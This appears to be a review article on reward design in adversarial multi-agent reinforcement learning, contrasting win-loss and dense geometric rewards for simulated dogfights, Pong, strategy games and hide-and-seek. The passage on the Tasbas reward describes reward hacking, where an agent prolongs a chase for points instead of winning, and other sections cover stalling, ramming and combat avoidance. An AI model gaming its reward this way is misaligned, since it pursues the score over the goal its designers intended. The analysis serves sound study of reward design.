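# Win-loss rewards and dense geometric rewards in adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning

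## Adversarial games, returns and the two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning puts two or more agents with opposed interests in the same environment, as in a strategy game, a drone race or a simulated dogfight. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea of reinforcement learning as fixing the agent's aim and leaving its behaviour open. The designer sets this aim through the reward, so a mistake in the reward directly affects what the agent learns.

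In a simple example of a dogfight, two aircraft fight with guns that hit only from close behind, so each tries to get behind the other. A program flies each aircraft and makes ten decisions a second. The fight ends when one aircraft shoots the other down, or in a draw after sixty seconds. That allows up to 600 decisions per fight, an ordinary length for this kind of work. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses drone-interception episodes of up to ten seconds and 1,000 time steps.

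### States, policies and returns

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft. An action is what an agent does at one step, such as setting the stick and throttle. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action given the state, or given the observation if the agent sees only part of the state. A reward is the number an agent receives after a step.

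Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. For an episode with steps 0 to n,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Its effect over a long fight is large. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated wrestlers and penalty takers with γ = 0.995. At that setting a win worth 1 that comes 600 steps later adds only about 0.05 to the return at the first decision. With γ = 0.99 it would add about 0.002.

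When two agents learn at once, the return of each depends on the policies of both. The standard model is a Markov game, in which all agents choose actions, the current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Designers often treat the opponent as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact while the opponent's policy is fixed but wrong once the opponent also learns.

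A Markov game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, write V(μ, ν) for the first player's expected return when the first player uses policy μ and the second uses ν. The pair (μ₀, ν₀) is then an equilibrium if, for every other μ and ν,

V(μ, ν₀) ≤ V(μ₀, ν₀) ≤ V(μ₀, ν).

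The left inequality means that the first player cannot raise its return by switching, and the right one means that the second player cannot lower it by switching.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *FightLadder*, a test platform built from fighting video games, that a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser makes all of their games zero-sum. At least one equilibrium then exists, and no opponent can exploit a policy that belongs to it. They also note that adding a dense reward can make a game no longer zero-sum. In the dogfight, for example, if each aircraft is rewarded for pointing its nose at the other, two aircraft flying straight at each other both receive the full reward, so their rewards do not sum to zero.

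The opponents usually come from self-play, which means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. This keeps the opponent about as good as the learner. Bansal and colleagues found that training against only the newest opponent let one side pull ahead early and left the other unable to recover, so they drew opponents at random from older versions. Training against only the newest version can also work, however. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game against its current self alone, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

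### Why one result says little about 600 decisions

Suppose that each aircraft in the dogfight receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw at the last step. This reward shows who won, but not whether the opening climb, a tight turn in the twelfth second or the final burst of gunfire decided the fight. Working out which earlier decisions produced a later result is the problem of credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the problem from a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who observed that each success involves a vast number of internal decisions.

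A result with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits of information about the 600 decisions in a fight. The most basic learners raise the probability of every action in a fight that went well and lower the probability of every action in a fight that went badly, including the good turns that came before the blunder. Over many fights the errors cancel, because good turns occur more often in wins, but this happens slowly. If one particular turn raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, it takes about 20,000 fights with the turn and another 20,000 without it for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

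Most current methods improve on this by also learning a value function, an estimate of the return that will follow from each state. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 for entering the last cell, an 80% chance that each step succeeds, and γ = 0.9. Although the reward arrives only once, the middle cell has a value of about 0.98 and the first cell about 0.86, so the agent can tell from the values alone which way to move at each step. A good value function would guide every turn in the dogfight in the same way, but the agent has to learn it from the same scarce results.

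Pignatelli and colleagues explain that most methods use recency as a rough guide to causation, so they credit the actions just before a result whether or not those actions caused it. In the dogfight, the last correction of aim gets much more credit than the climb forty seconds earlier. Many steps deserve hardly any credit. Straka and colleagues found that much of their training data came from positions whose outcome was already decided. They fitted twice as many training rounds into 24 hours by training only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated effect, whether good or bad.

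Exploration is a separate problem from credit assignment, but the two are easy to confuse because the agent fails to learn in both cases. An agent has to win at least once before it can credit any action for a win. Bansal and colleagues describe a simulated penalty taker that starts with random movements. It cannot yet walk, so it almost never gets the ball past the defender and has almost no successes to learn from.

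Straka and colleagues met the same obstacle in Generals.io, a game that a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. On a full-size map the bases start at least 17 steps apart, so a random player rarely captures one. They began training with the bases two to six cells apart and widened the gap over five stages, moving on each time the agent won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against a random opponent. The reward stayed at +1 and −1 throughout, and the agent learned from the final result alone, even though self-play games averaged about 730 turns. In that game, finding the first wins seems to have been harder than working out which moves led to them.

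### What "sparse" and "continuous" run together

A win-loss reward is given only when an episode ends, and depends on who won, lost or drew. A dense reward is non-zero at all or most steps. A geometric reward is a dense reward computed from the agents' relative position, distance and heading. Designers often combine win-loss and geometric rewards. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives a weight of 0.3 to a result reward of +1000 or −1000, 0.4 to a dense term, and 0.3 to a penalty for being under missile attack. The dense term depends on distance and on the antenna train angle, which is the angle between an aircraft's heading and the line to its opponent.

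The usual labels for the two main kinds are "sparse" for the win-loss reward and "dense" or "continuous" for the geometric one. These labels run together three properties that can vary separately:

- how often the reward arrives;
- whether its size is graded, so that a slightly better position earns slightly more, or takes only a few fixed values;
- whether it measures the goal or a stand-in for the goal, meaning something that tends to go with winning.

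A designer could reward the winner of the dogfight according to how little damage its aircraft took. That reward would come once, like a win-loss reward, but it would be graded, like most geometric rewards. Because it would depend on damage, it would also measure something slightly different from winning.

A reward can be given at nearly every step and still measure the goal directly, as in hide-and-seek, where the hiders' goal is to stay out of sight. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Episodes lasted 240 steps, with no such reward in the first 40 per cent, while the hiders prepared. The reward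 did not depend on distance or angle, so the penalty was the same for a hider glimpsed across the arena as for one standing in the open. The hiders learned to build shelters and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, although neither was directly rewarded.

Whether a reward measures the goal therefore depends on the game as well as the formula. If the dogfight were a training exercise scored by how many seconds each aircraft spends behind the other, a reward for every step spent behind the opponent would be the score. In a fight that ends with a kill, the same reward is only a proxy for winning.

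Frequent rewards do not guarantee quick learning either. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the hiders needed about 132 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away from the seekers. They had to build during the preparation phase, when the reward was zero, and the benefit came only later, so the credit assignment problem remained. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues more generally that sparse rewards are not what makes credit assignment hard. For example, if every dogfight has the same fixed length and we add 1 to the reward at every step, the reward becomes dense and every return rises by the same amount, but the agent learns nothing new about which turn mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a better measure, information sparsity, which is based on how much the predicted distribution of returns changes once the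 action is known. If it barely changes for any action under any policy, the agent has little to learn from, however often the rewards arrive.

A reward's published label may not match its terms. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) calls its drone-racing reward sparse, and its introduction describes agents rewarded only for finishing a lap ahead of the opponent. The listed reward gives 50 points for that, but also 10 for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing one while behind. It subtracts a penalty for crashes and, at every step, a small penalty for sharp rotation commands. The total is dense by the definition used here, and the 5 points for passing a gate while behind reward something other than winning. The label is accurate in that no term prescribes a path, whereas the dense reward used for comparison gives points for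 every reduction in distance to the next gate.

| Reward | When it arrives | Graded? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a Generals.io game (Straka and colleagues) | Once, at the end | No | The goal |
| Hidden or seen (Baker and colleagues) | Every step after the preparation phase | No | The goal |
| Damage dealt and received (Li and colleagues) | When a blow lands | Yes | A stand-in, with a bonus for the win |
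| Distance closed on the next gate (Pasumarti and colleagues) | Every step | Yes | A stand-in |
| Angle and distance in air combat (*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*) | Every step | Yes | A stand-in |

### The designer's problem

When combat is decided by kills, a win-loss reward matches the goal, but agents may learn slowly from it. Li and colleagues found that their baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from this reward, so they trained them on damage instead. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* cites poor exploration and unstable training as reasons for adding geometric terms, though it also cites earlier air-combat work that trained on kills alone.

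Straka and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much a win-loss reward slows learning. They trained four agents on the win-loss reward alone and four with an added shaping reward, which is meant to make learning easier. After 24 hours the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70 per cent of games. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, or about 63 per cent. The full agent had no shaping and trained on roughly ten times as much play. One drawback of a win-loss reward is therefore the extra computing time it needs, which a team with enough computing power may choose to accept.

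A geometric reward avoids the wait for a win or loss by using the designer's guess at a value function. For example, it rewards an agent immediately for being behind the opponent, because that position is usually good. Even if the guess is sound, the reward can still define a goal other than winning. Li and colleagues chose their damage reward so that the policy that wins more should also receive more reward on average. They add that a user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing the weights, so the reward reflects a preference about fighting style as well as winning.

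In the dogfight the gap can be much wider. Suppose a geometric reward gives 1 for every step an aircraft spends directly behind its opponent, with γ = 0.995, and the aircraft reaches that position at step 100. If it shoots the opponent down at step 120, the fight ends and the aircraft's return is about 12. If it holds its fire and follows the opponent until time runs out, its return is about 111. With a win-loss reward, its return is about 0.55 for the kill and 0 for the chase.

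## Scoring wins, losses, draws and time limits

A designer using a win-loss reward has to assign a number to every way an episode can end. The dogfight example used the usual values of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) uses these values for a small grid version of soccer, where both sides get 0 if nobody has scored after 50 moves. *StarCraft II* (2017), which turned the strategy game into a research environment, also uses them and calls them "the real reward that we care about". Other designers choose different numbers, and the choice can change how agents play.

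### What a draw is worth

Suppose an aircraft in the dogfight can secure a draw by circling until time runs out. It can also attack, which brings a win with probability p and otherwise a loss. Write W, D and L for the payoffs of a win, a draw and a loss. If we ignore discounting for now, attacking has the higher expected return when

pW + (1 − p)L > D, or equivalently p > (D − L) / (W − L).

With payoffs of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the aircraft should attack if its chance of winning is above one half. Payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 give the same threshold. Without discounting, the threshold depends only on where the draw's payoff falls between those for a loss and a win.

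Several simulated wrestling games score a draw closer to a loss than to a win. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) gives +2000 for a win, −2000 for a loss and −1000 to each wrestler for a draw, which lowers the chance of winning needed to justify an attack to one quarter. *CompetEvo* (2024) uses the same numbers for its sumo matches and explains that agents might not learn to attack without the penalty. That is plausible, but its experiments compare body shapes rather than payoffs, so they do not show how much the penalty helped. Bansal and colleagues gave both wrestlers −1000 for a draw, the same as for a loss, so any chance of winning justifies an attack.

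If a draw scores the same as a loss, an agent that can no longer win has no reason to defend itself. An aircraft with an opponent on its tail would gain nothing by evading until time ran out, and its opponent would get little practice against determined defence. Scoring a draw at −1000 and a loss at −2000 gives the agent a reason to hold out. Under both schemes the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two wrestlers' rewards for a draw add up to −2000, so an equilibrium policy is no longer guaranteed to be unexploitable.

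### When time runs out

In *TABX*, a simulator of battles between small teams, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) give agents +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They report that the negative reward often made agents avoid combat. The threshold above may explain this. A beginner that wins one fight in ten has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from fighting, so hiding is better if it leads to a draw worth 0. The beginner then gets little practice at fighting and stays weak. If a loss and a draw both earned 0, the expected reward would be 0.1 for fighting and 0 for hiding.

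TABX discourages hiding through its rule for time limits. When time runs out, the simulator compares the two teams' average remaining health, measured as a fraction of each unit's maximum, and the healthier team wins. If the averages are equal, the allied team loses. When nobody fights, every unit keeps full health and the averages are equal, so a learning team on the allied side gets −1.

The rule still allows a team to do a little damage and then keep away until the end. Its effect also depends on the opponent. In the main experiments, the enemy team follows a fixed program that seeks out and approaches its targets. If both teams were learning, the enemy team could win by preventing any fight from starting. Lee and colleagues give no figures with their remark about avoidance. TABX also gives a dense reward for changes in health, so the final payoff was not the only influence on play.

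A designer can also penalise the timeout itself. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *HARL-A*, use this approach for robot sumo. Each team's final reward is

κ × (opponent out − own team out − timeout),

where each term in the brackets is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and κ sets the scale. A timeout with everyone still in the ring costs each team κ, as much as a loss.

In games where the players have different roles, the time limit can decide the winner. Bansal and colleagues trained a runner to get past a blocker. If the runner fails, it receives −1000, and the blocker receives +1000 if it is still standing at the end or 0 if it has fallen. Stalling is the blocker's job, so the designer has no reason to discourage it. The lower payoff for a fallen blocker rewards it for staying upright as well as stopping the runner. The same approach would suit a dogfight in which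 one aircraft defends an airfield and only has to keep the other away for sixty seconds.

All of these rules treat the time limit as part of the contest. Sometimes the limit is only there to save computing time, and then the true result of an unfinished episode is unknown. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program that capped games at about 250 plies (a ply is one move by one side). When a game reached the cap, the program searched ahead from the final position and used its estimate of the result instead of scoring a draw.

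Braun tested such estimates by continuing some games past the cap. At an early stage of training, the search estimate had a mean squared error of 0.444, against 0.491 for an estimate based on piece count. At a later stage, the errors fell to 0.193 and 0.388 respectively. An estimate from search therefore becomes more useful as the player improves.

Poor handling of capped games can also damage training. An earlier version of Braun's program searched less deeply late in long games and left those positions out of its main training data. It then often failed to finish games it was winning. In the worst period, 27–32% of games reached the cap, and 36–38% of the positions admitted for training took their result from an estimate at the cut-off. These estimates were unreliable and made the program even worse at finishing games, so more games reached the cap. The program recovered after Braun restored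 the late positions, added a full search at the cut-off and made several other changes.

An agent also needs to know how much time is left. The same position in the dogfight can be worth attacking from with forty seconds left but worth only a draw with two seconds left. If the observation doesn't include the clock, the value function has to average over these cases. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a chess engine, written by the language model Claude Fable 5, that valued a draw at 0.6 of a pawn at ply 170, rising to nine pawns at ply 280, so that it would steer towards a draw before it ran out of moves. This rule was part of the engine's code, not a training reward, but an agent trained under a move limit has to learn something similar.

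### When both sides are destroyed

Two aircraft that meet head-on may shoot each other down. Scoring this as a draw gives a losing pilot a reason to ram the opponent. If an aircraft is certain to lose, a collision raises its reward from −1 to 0.

The score for mutual destruction also affects whether evenly matched aircraft accept a head-on pass. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being the only survivor, and there is a 40% chance that both go down. If mutual destruction scores 0, the pass has an expected return of 0, the same as breaking away for a draw. If it scores −1 for both, the expected return falls to −0.4, so breaking away is better.

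Peterson and colleagues give a reward of 0 when robots from both teams leave the ring at the same moment. A timeout carries the same penalty as a loss in their game, so a double exit is better for both teams than a timeout. Their four-legged robots learned to drag wheeled opponents out of the ring, but dragging is also a good way to win outright, so this behavior does not show that the reward for a double exit mattered.

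The right score depends on what the simulation represents. An air force that values its aircraft should count mutual destruction as a loss for both sides, but the same outcome may count as a win for a cheap interceptor drone sent to bring down an expensive target.

### Unequal payoffs for winning and losing

A designer who wants careful agents might penalize a loss more than they reward a win. Suppose a win in the dogfight scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. The win probability above which attacking beats a draw then rises from one half to two thirds. In self-play, two equally good aircraft each win half of their decisive fights, for an average score of −0.5, so both do better if neither attacks and the fight ends in a draw.

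*MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project by Wang and Soatto, tested payoffs of this kind in a 20-turn war game for two players. With rewards taken from the game's own rules, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto then tried a heavier penalty for bad outcomes and, separately, a penalty for taking actions. Both changes led to passive play and many timeouts. Even a small action penalty can have a large effect, since 0.05 per turn over 20 turns adds up to as much as a win worth 1.

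Wang and Soatto suggest that the original rules already rewarded caution, so the added terms rewarded it a second time. The evidence is weak because the altered runs never improved steadily, which the project required before comparing playing styles, and the report's text gives no timeout percentages.

*Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), an older experiment with the video game Pong, shows the effect of unequal rewards more clearly. Two agents learned to play each other from screen images, each using its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. Conceding a point always gave a reward of −1. Only the reward for scoring, written ρ, varied, from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, and at ρ = −1 both players receive −1 whenever the ball goes out.

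The experiment used three measures of behaviour. The number of paddle bounces per point shows how long the rallies last. The number of wall bounces per paddle bounce shows how often the players hit the ball at sharp angles, which makes it harder to return. Serving time is the number of steps before the player who has just scored puts the ball back into play. If that player never chooses to serve, the random actions included in its play restart the game after about 400 steps. An earlier version of the study, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), gives these averages over ten games for each setting:

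| Payoff for scoring (ρ) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Serving time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Serving was the first behaviour to change as ρ, the reward for scoring, fell. Agents took longer to serve, and at ρ = 0 and below they stopped choosing to serve. Conceding gave −1, so the expected reward from one exchange between equal players is (ρ − 1)/2, which is negative whenever ρ is below 1. Not serving in Pong is comparable to avoiding combat, and it appeared even though scoring still gave a higher reward than conceding.

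The agents cooperated fully only at the two lowest settings of ρ. Both sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, which could keep a rally going indefinitely. They did not manage this in every rally, so rally lengths varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 543 bounces at ρ = −1.

An endless rally would also have been the best result for both agents at ρ = −0.25 and −0.5, but their rallies stayed short. Tampuu and colleagues explain that agents that cannot yet keep the ball in play do better by competing for the smaller penalty. So the agents' skill, as well as the payoffs, affects what they learn. In the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong in every setting, and they found the same general pattern. The averages come from games between trained agents, so they do not show how much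 the results would vary if training were repeated.

### Discounting and the length of an episode

The calculations so far have ignored when an episode ends. With a discount factor γ, a win T steps from now is worth γᵀ and a loss is worth −γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, a win is worth 0.37 after 100 steps but only 0.007 after 500, so a winning agent has a reason to finish quickly. A losing agent has a reason to stall, because a defeat delayed for 500 steps is worth −0.007, almost as good as a draw.

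Winning sooner can require taking risks. Suppose an aircraft in the dogfight is sure to win if it waits for a good shot, but can end the fight 100 steps (ten seconds) sooner by taking a shot that might leave it exposed and make it lose. The early shot has the higher return if 2p − 1 > γ¹⁰⁰, where p is the aircraft's chance of winning if it takes that shot. The last column of the table gives the value of p at which the two choices have equal returns.

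| Discount factor | Win after 100 steps | Win after 500 steps | Chance of winning at which the early shot breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 68% |
| 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 95% |

At γ = 0.99, the aircraft will accept almost a one-in-three chance of losing a fight it was sure to win in order to finish ten seconds earlier. A designer who cares only about the result would never want this trade. If both aircraft use the same discount factor and their payoffs sum to zero, the game remains zero-sum, but speed now affects the payoffs.

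With discounting, adding a constant to the payoffs can also change how an agent behaves. If the payoffs are +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a losing agent has a reason to delay a certain defeat, because discounting shrinks the penalty. Adding 1 to each payoff removes that reason, since the agent then gets 0 for a loss whenever the fight ends.

Some designers use discounting to speed up play. When many of Braun's chess games were approaching the cap, he multiplied values in the search by 0.99 for every ply and applied a weaker discount of 0.998 per ply to the results used in training. He points out that discounting also makes a delayed loss less bad. The program got better at finishing games, but he had made several changes at about the same time, so it is unclear whether discounting helped.

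Heavy discounting also weakens the signal for opening moves. If a win is worth only 0.007 at the start of an episode, small errors in the value function can hide the difference between a good opening and a bad one. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about TABX, where long episodes leave the discounted win-loss reward with a narrow range. They found that agents with larger errors in their value estimates tended to get lower returns, with a correlation of −0.82. A higher discount factor preserves more of the signal but makes the estimates noisier, because each return then depends on more of what happens later, including chance events and the opponent's choices.

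### When few episodes are decisive

An agent cannot learn from results that never vary. This often happens against a strong fixed opponent, because an untrained agent loses every time. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that a win-loss reward worked well against the game's built-in opponent at low difficulty but relatively poorly at level 7 of 10.

Symmetric self-play, in which both sides have the same role and abilities, avoids that problem. Every decisive episode has a winner and a loser, so even two beginners produce as many wins as losses. Straka and colleagues showed with Generals.io that long episodes need not prevent learning either. The obstacle is often a lack of decisive episodes. Two untrained aircraft, or two expert defenders, may fly for sixty seconds without either getting into a firing position.

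Better play can therefore weaken the signal. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models by self-play on text games, scoring each draw as 0. On a fixed set of three games, the share of draws rose from 7–13% early in training to 25–31% at the end. With the same learning method on a much larger collection of games, it rose from 3–6% to 11–15%. Each game in that collection had to produce a winner in at least 25% of test matches between two simple programs.

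Training compared results within groups of repeated plays of the same game. In the runs that used the study's own learning method, 4–13% of these groups contained only identical results. The method could still produce non-zero updates from such a group, but if every available action leads to the same result, those updates are only noise and average to zero.

A penalty for draws does not solve this on its own. If every fight is a draw, both aircraft receive −0.5 every time and have no better outcome to learn from. The penalty starts to work once some fights are decisive. In symmetric self-play, the two aircraft's rewards in a decisive fight average 0, so scoring draws at −0.5 pushes both towards actions that lead to a decision. Scoring draws at 0 matches that average and creates no general pressure to engage.

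Peterson and colleagues warn that the signal can also disappear if one value function serves both teams in a zero-sum game, because the +1 for one team and the −1 for the other push its estimates towards zero, whoever is winning. They therefore give each team its own value function. *GameSmith* uses one model for both players but calculates each player's return separately for the same reason.

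## Building a reward from relative geometry

A geometric reward lets the agent learn even from indecisive fights, since sixty seconds of circling gives it 600 reward values. Most air-combat versions start from the distance between the aircraft and two angles. The antenna train angle (ATA) is the angle between the agent's nose and the line to the opponent, and the aspect angle (AA) is the angle between the opponent's tail and the line to the agent. When both angles are zero, the agent is behind its opponent and aiming at it, and when both are 180°, the roles are reversed.

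The opponent's two angles add no information, because its ATA is 180° minus the agent's AA and its AA is 180° minus the agent's ATA. A formula that uses both of the agent's angles therefore accounts for the danger to the agent as well as its opportunity.

### From angles and distance to one score

Ma, Ma and Song (2014), in *A Case Study on Air Combat Decision Using Approximated Dynamic Programming*, combined the three measurements into one score. In their simulation, a plane reaches a firing position when its AA is below 60°, its ATA is below 30° and the target is within weapon range. It wins by holding that position for ten seconds. A simple reward would give +1 to the attacker in that position, −1 to the target and 0 everywhere else. Ma and colleagues expected planes to spend too long searching for the firing position under that reward, so they used a score that changes everywhere:

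S = ½ [(1 − AA/180) + (1 − ATA/180)] × exp(−(d − d₀)/c)

Here d is the distance between the planes, d₀ is the desired distance for the weapon, and c sets how quickly the score falls as the planes separate. The reward is 2S − 1, which is +1 for a plane aiming perfectly from behind at the desired distance and −1 for the plane it is attacking.

*Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (2021) describes a closely related formula, the McGrew score, which peaks at the desired distance. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020) uses the McGrew score as the reward for each action and sets the desired distance halfway between a gun's minimum range of 153 m and its maximum of 914 m. The task is to follow a manoeuvring aircraft, so the score closely matches the goal.

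Ma and colleagues print the formula with d − d₀ in the exponent rather than |d − d₀|, so the score keeps rising as the planes get closer than the desired distance. If d₀ is 534 m and c is 500 m, a plane with perfect aim from 153 m behind its opponent would have S = 2.1, although the intended maximum is 1. With |d − d₀|, S would be 0.47.

Some rewards leave out the aspect angle. The dense term in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* is (1 − ATA/180) × exp(−d/D), where D is a distance scale. The table compares this approach with one that includes the aspect angle. The third column assumes the desired distance, and the last column leaves out the distance factor, exp(−d/D).

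| Position | ATA and AA | Both angles (Ma and colleagues) | ATA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, aiming at it | 0°, 0° | +1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0°, 180° | 0 | 1 |
| Tail to tail, flying apart | 180°, 0° | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent behind, aiming at the agent | 180°, 180° | −1 | 0 |

With ATA alone, flying into the opponent's guns scores as well as sitting safely behind it. Using both angles fixes this, but averaging them gives a head-on pass the same score as flying directly away, which is far less dangerous.

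Ma and colleagues' reward is also zero-sum only at the desired distance. The angle parts of the two planes' scores add up to 1, but the distance factor shrinks both scores as the planes separate. At long range each plane's reward approaches −1 whatever its angles, so a plane that has escaped gets as low a reward as one about to be shot. Ma and colleagues trained one plane against an opponent that followed a fixed search method, but in self-play this reward would give both planes a reason to stay close.

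*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a thesis on generating air-combat behaviour, raises another objection: a score at every step may discourage an agent from accepting a worse position now for a better one later, such as a defensive manoeuvre that sets up a missile shot. Toubman notes that this depends on the discount factor. Suppose a manoeuvre earns −0.5 per step for 20 steps and then leads to a position that earns +1 per step, while flying straight earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the manoeuvre has a higher discounted return than flying straight if the agent holds the new position for at least 12 steps. With γ = 0.9, its return is lower however long the agent stays there.

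### The reward of Tasbas, Sahin and Ure

Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques*, used a simpler rule for two aircraft in a flat, closed arena. At each step an aircraft can turn by 10° or hold its heading, and can change its speed slightly between 4 and 8 m/s. Episodes last 200 steps, with γ = 0.99. The reward depends on which of four situations applies, with all angles taken as sizes:

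| Situation | Agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Distance below 10 m (collision) | −1 |
| 10–100 m, agent's ATA at most 30° and AA below 60° | 1 − (agent's ATA)/30 |
| 10–100 m, opponent's ATA at most 30° and AA below 60° | (opponent's ATA)/30 − 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

An agent behind its opponent receives a reward of 1 for perfect aim, 0.5 when its nose is 15° off, and 0 at 30°. The opponent in front receives the negative of that reward. The two rewards always sum to zero except in a collision, when each aircraft receives −1.

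This reward has jumps, although Tasbas and colleagues call it continuous. An agent with perfect aim receives 1 at an aspect angle of 59° and 0 at 60°. Its reward also drops from 1 to 0 when the distance passes 100 m, and from 1 to −1 when the distance falls below 10 m. Only the ATA limit causes no jump, because the reward has shrunk to 0 by the time ATA reaches 30°.

An agent that is not yet in the rewarded position also gets no reward for moving closer to it. If two aircraft are between 10 and 100 m apart with random headings, the chance that the agent is in the rewarded position is 1/6 × 1/3, or 1 in 18. The opponent has the same chance, so neither side gets a reward in eight out of nine such arrangements. Random starting positions help, because some episodes begin with one aircraft already well placed. Ma and colleagues' score, by contrast, changes with every turn.

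### What this reward favours

The returns below follow from the formula. They are incentives, not behaviour that Tasbas and colleagues observed.

Without discounting, an agent that follows its opponent for 100 steps with its nose 15° off earns 50, while one that aims perfectly for 5 steps would earn 5 if the fight then ended. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 31.7 and 4.9. If a kill ends the fight, a long, loose chase would therefore earn more than a quick victory, as in the earlier dogfight example. This could lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal.

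The agents in this experiment did not face that choice during training because they controlled only speed and heading and could not fire a gun. Training episodes also evidently continued after an agent got into position. The best training score was 107, and an agent can earn at most 1 per step, so the agent with that score must have collected rewards for more than 100 steps.

In the evaluation, the first aircraft to reach the strike angle within striking distance won, and a fight with no winner after 200 steps was a tie. Training instead rewarded time spent behind the opponent. The two criteria usually agree, because an early arrival leaves more time to follow, but they can conflict. An agent that gets into position at step 40, aims perfectly for 5 steps and then overshoots wins the evaluation but may earn a reward of only 5 in training. An agent that holds the position from step 60 onwards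 could earn up to 140, but would lose the evaluation to an opponent that got into position at step 50.

Collisions raise a similar problem. Tasbas and colleagues do not state whether a collision ends a training episode. If it does, an agent loses 1 point by ramming its opponent, but 20 points (18.2 with discounting) over 20 steps with the opponent behind it and aiming perfectly. An agent that cannot escape its pursuer would therefore do better to ram it. If the episode continues, ramming is less attractive because the chase may resume. Two aircraft that meet head-on at full speed cross the collision zone in one or two steps, so each loses one or two points.

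*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its success reward only when a missile hits the opponent, so an agent cannot win by ramming. This would not deter an agent from ramming to escape a worse penalty. If a collision ended the episode in the game of Tasbas and colleagues, its penalty would have to exceed about 87 to rule out ramming in every case. An agent would receive that much discounted penalty if a perfectly aimed opponent stayed behind it for all 200 steps.

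Tasbas and colleagues justify their reward by defining the aim of air combat as getting behind the opponent and staying there for as long as possible. By that definition, a chase of 100 steps is a success. They contrast their reward with earlier ones based on winning or losing an episode, citing McGrew, How and colleagues (2010) as an example. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because McGrew and colleagues credit reward shaping as one reason their method succeeded. Ma and colleagues had also introduced a continuous reward nine years earlier, in a simulation with the same angle limits of 60° and 30°.

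Tasbas and colleagues did not compare their reward with a win-loss reward. Their experiments varied the noise in the agent's observations, the number of past observations it received, and the use of self-play. In one comparison, an agent trained by self-play beat an agent trained without it by 726 fights to 99, with 175 ties. Both learned from the same reward, so the result is evidence for self-play but not for or against the choice of reward.

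### Adding threats, safety and the result

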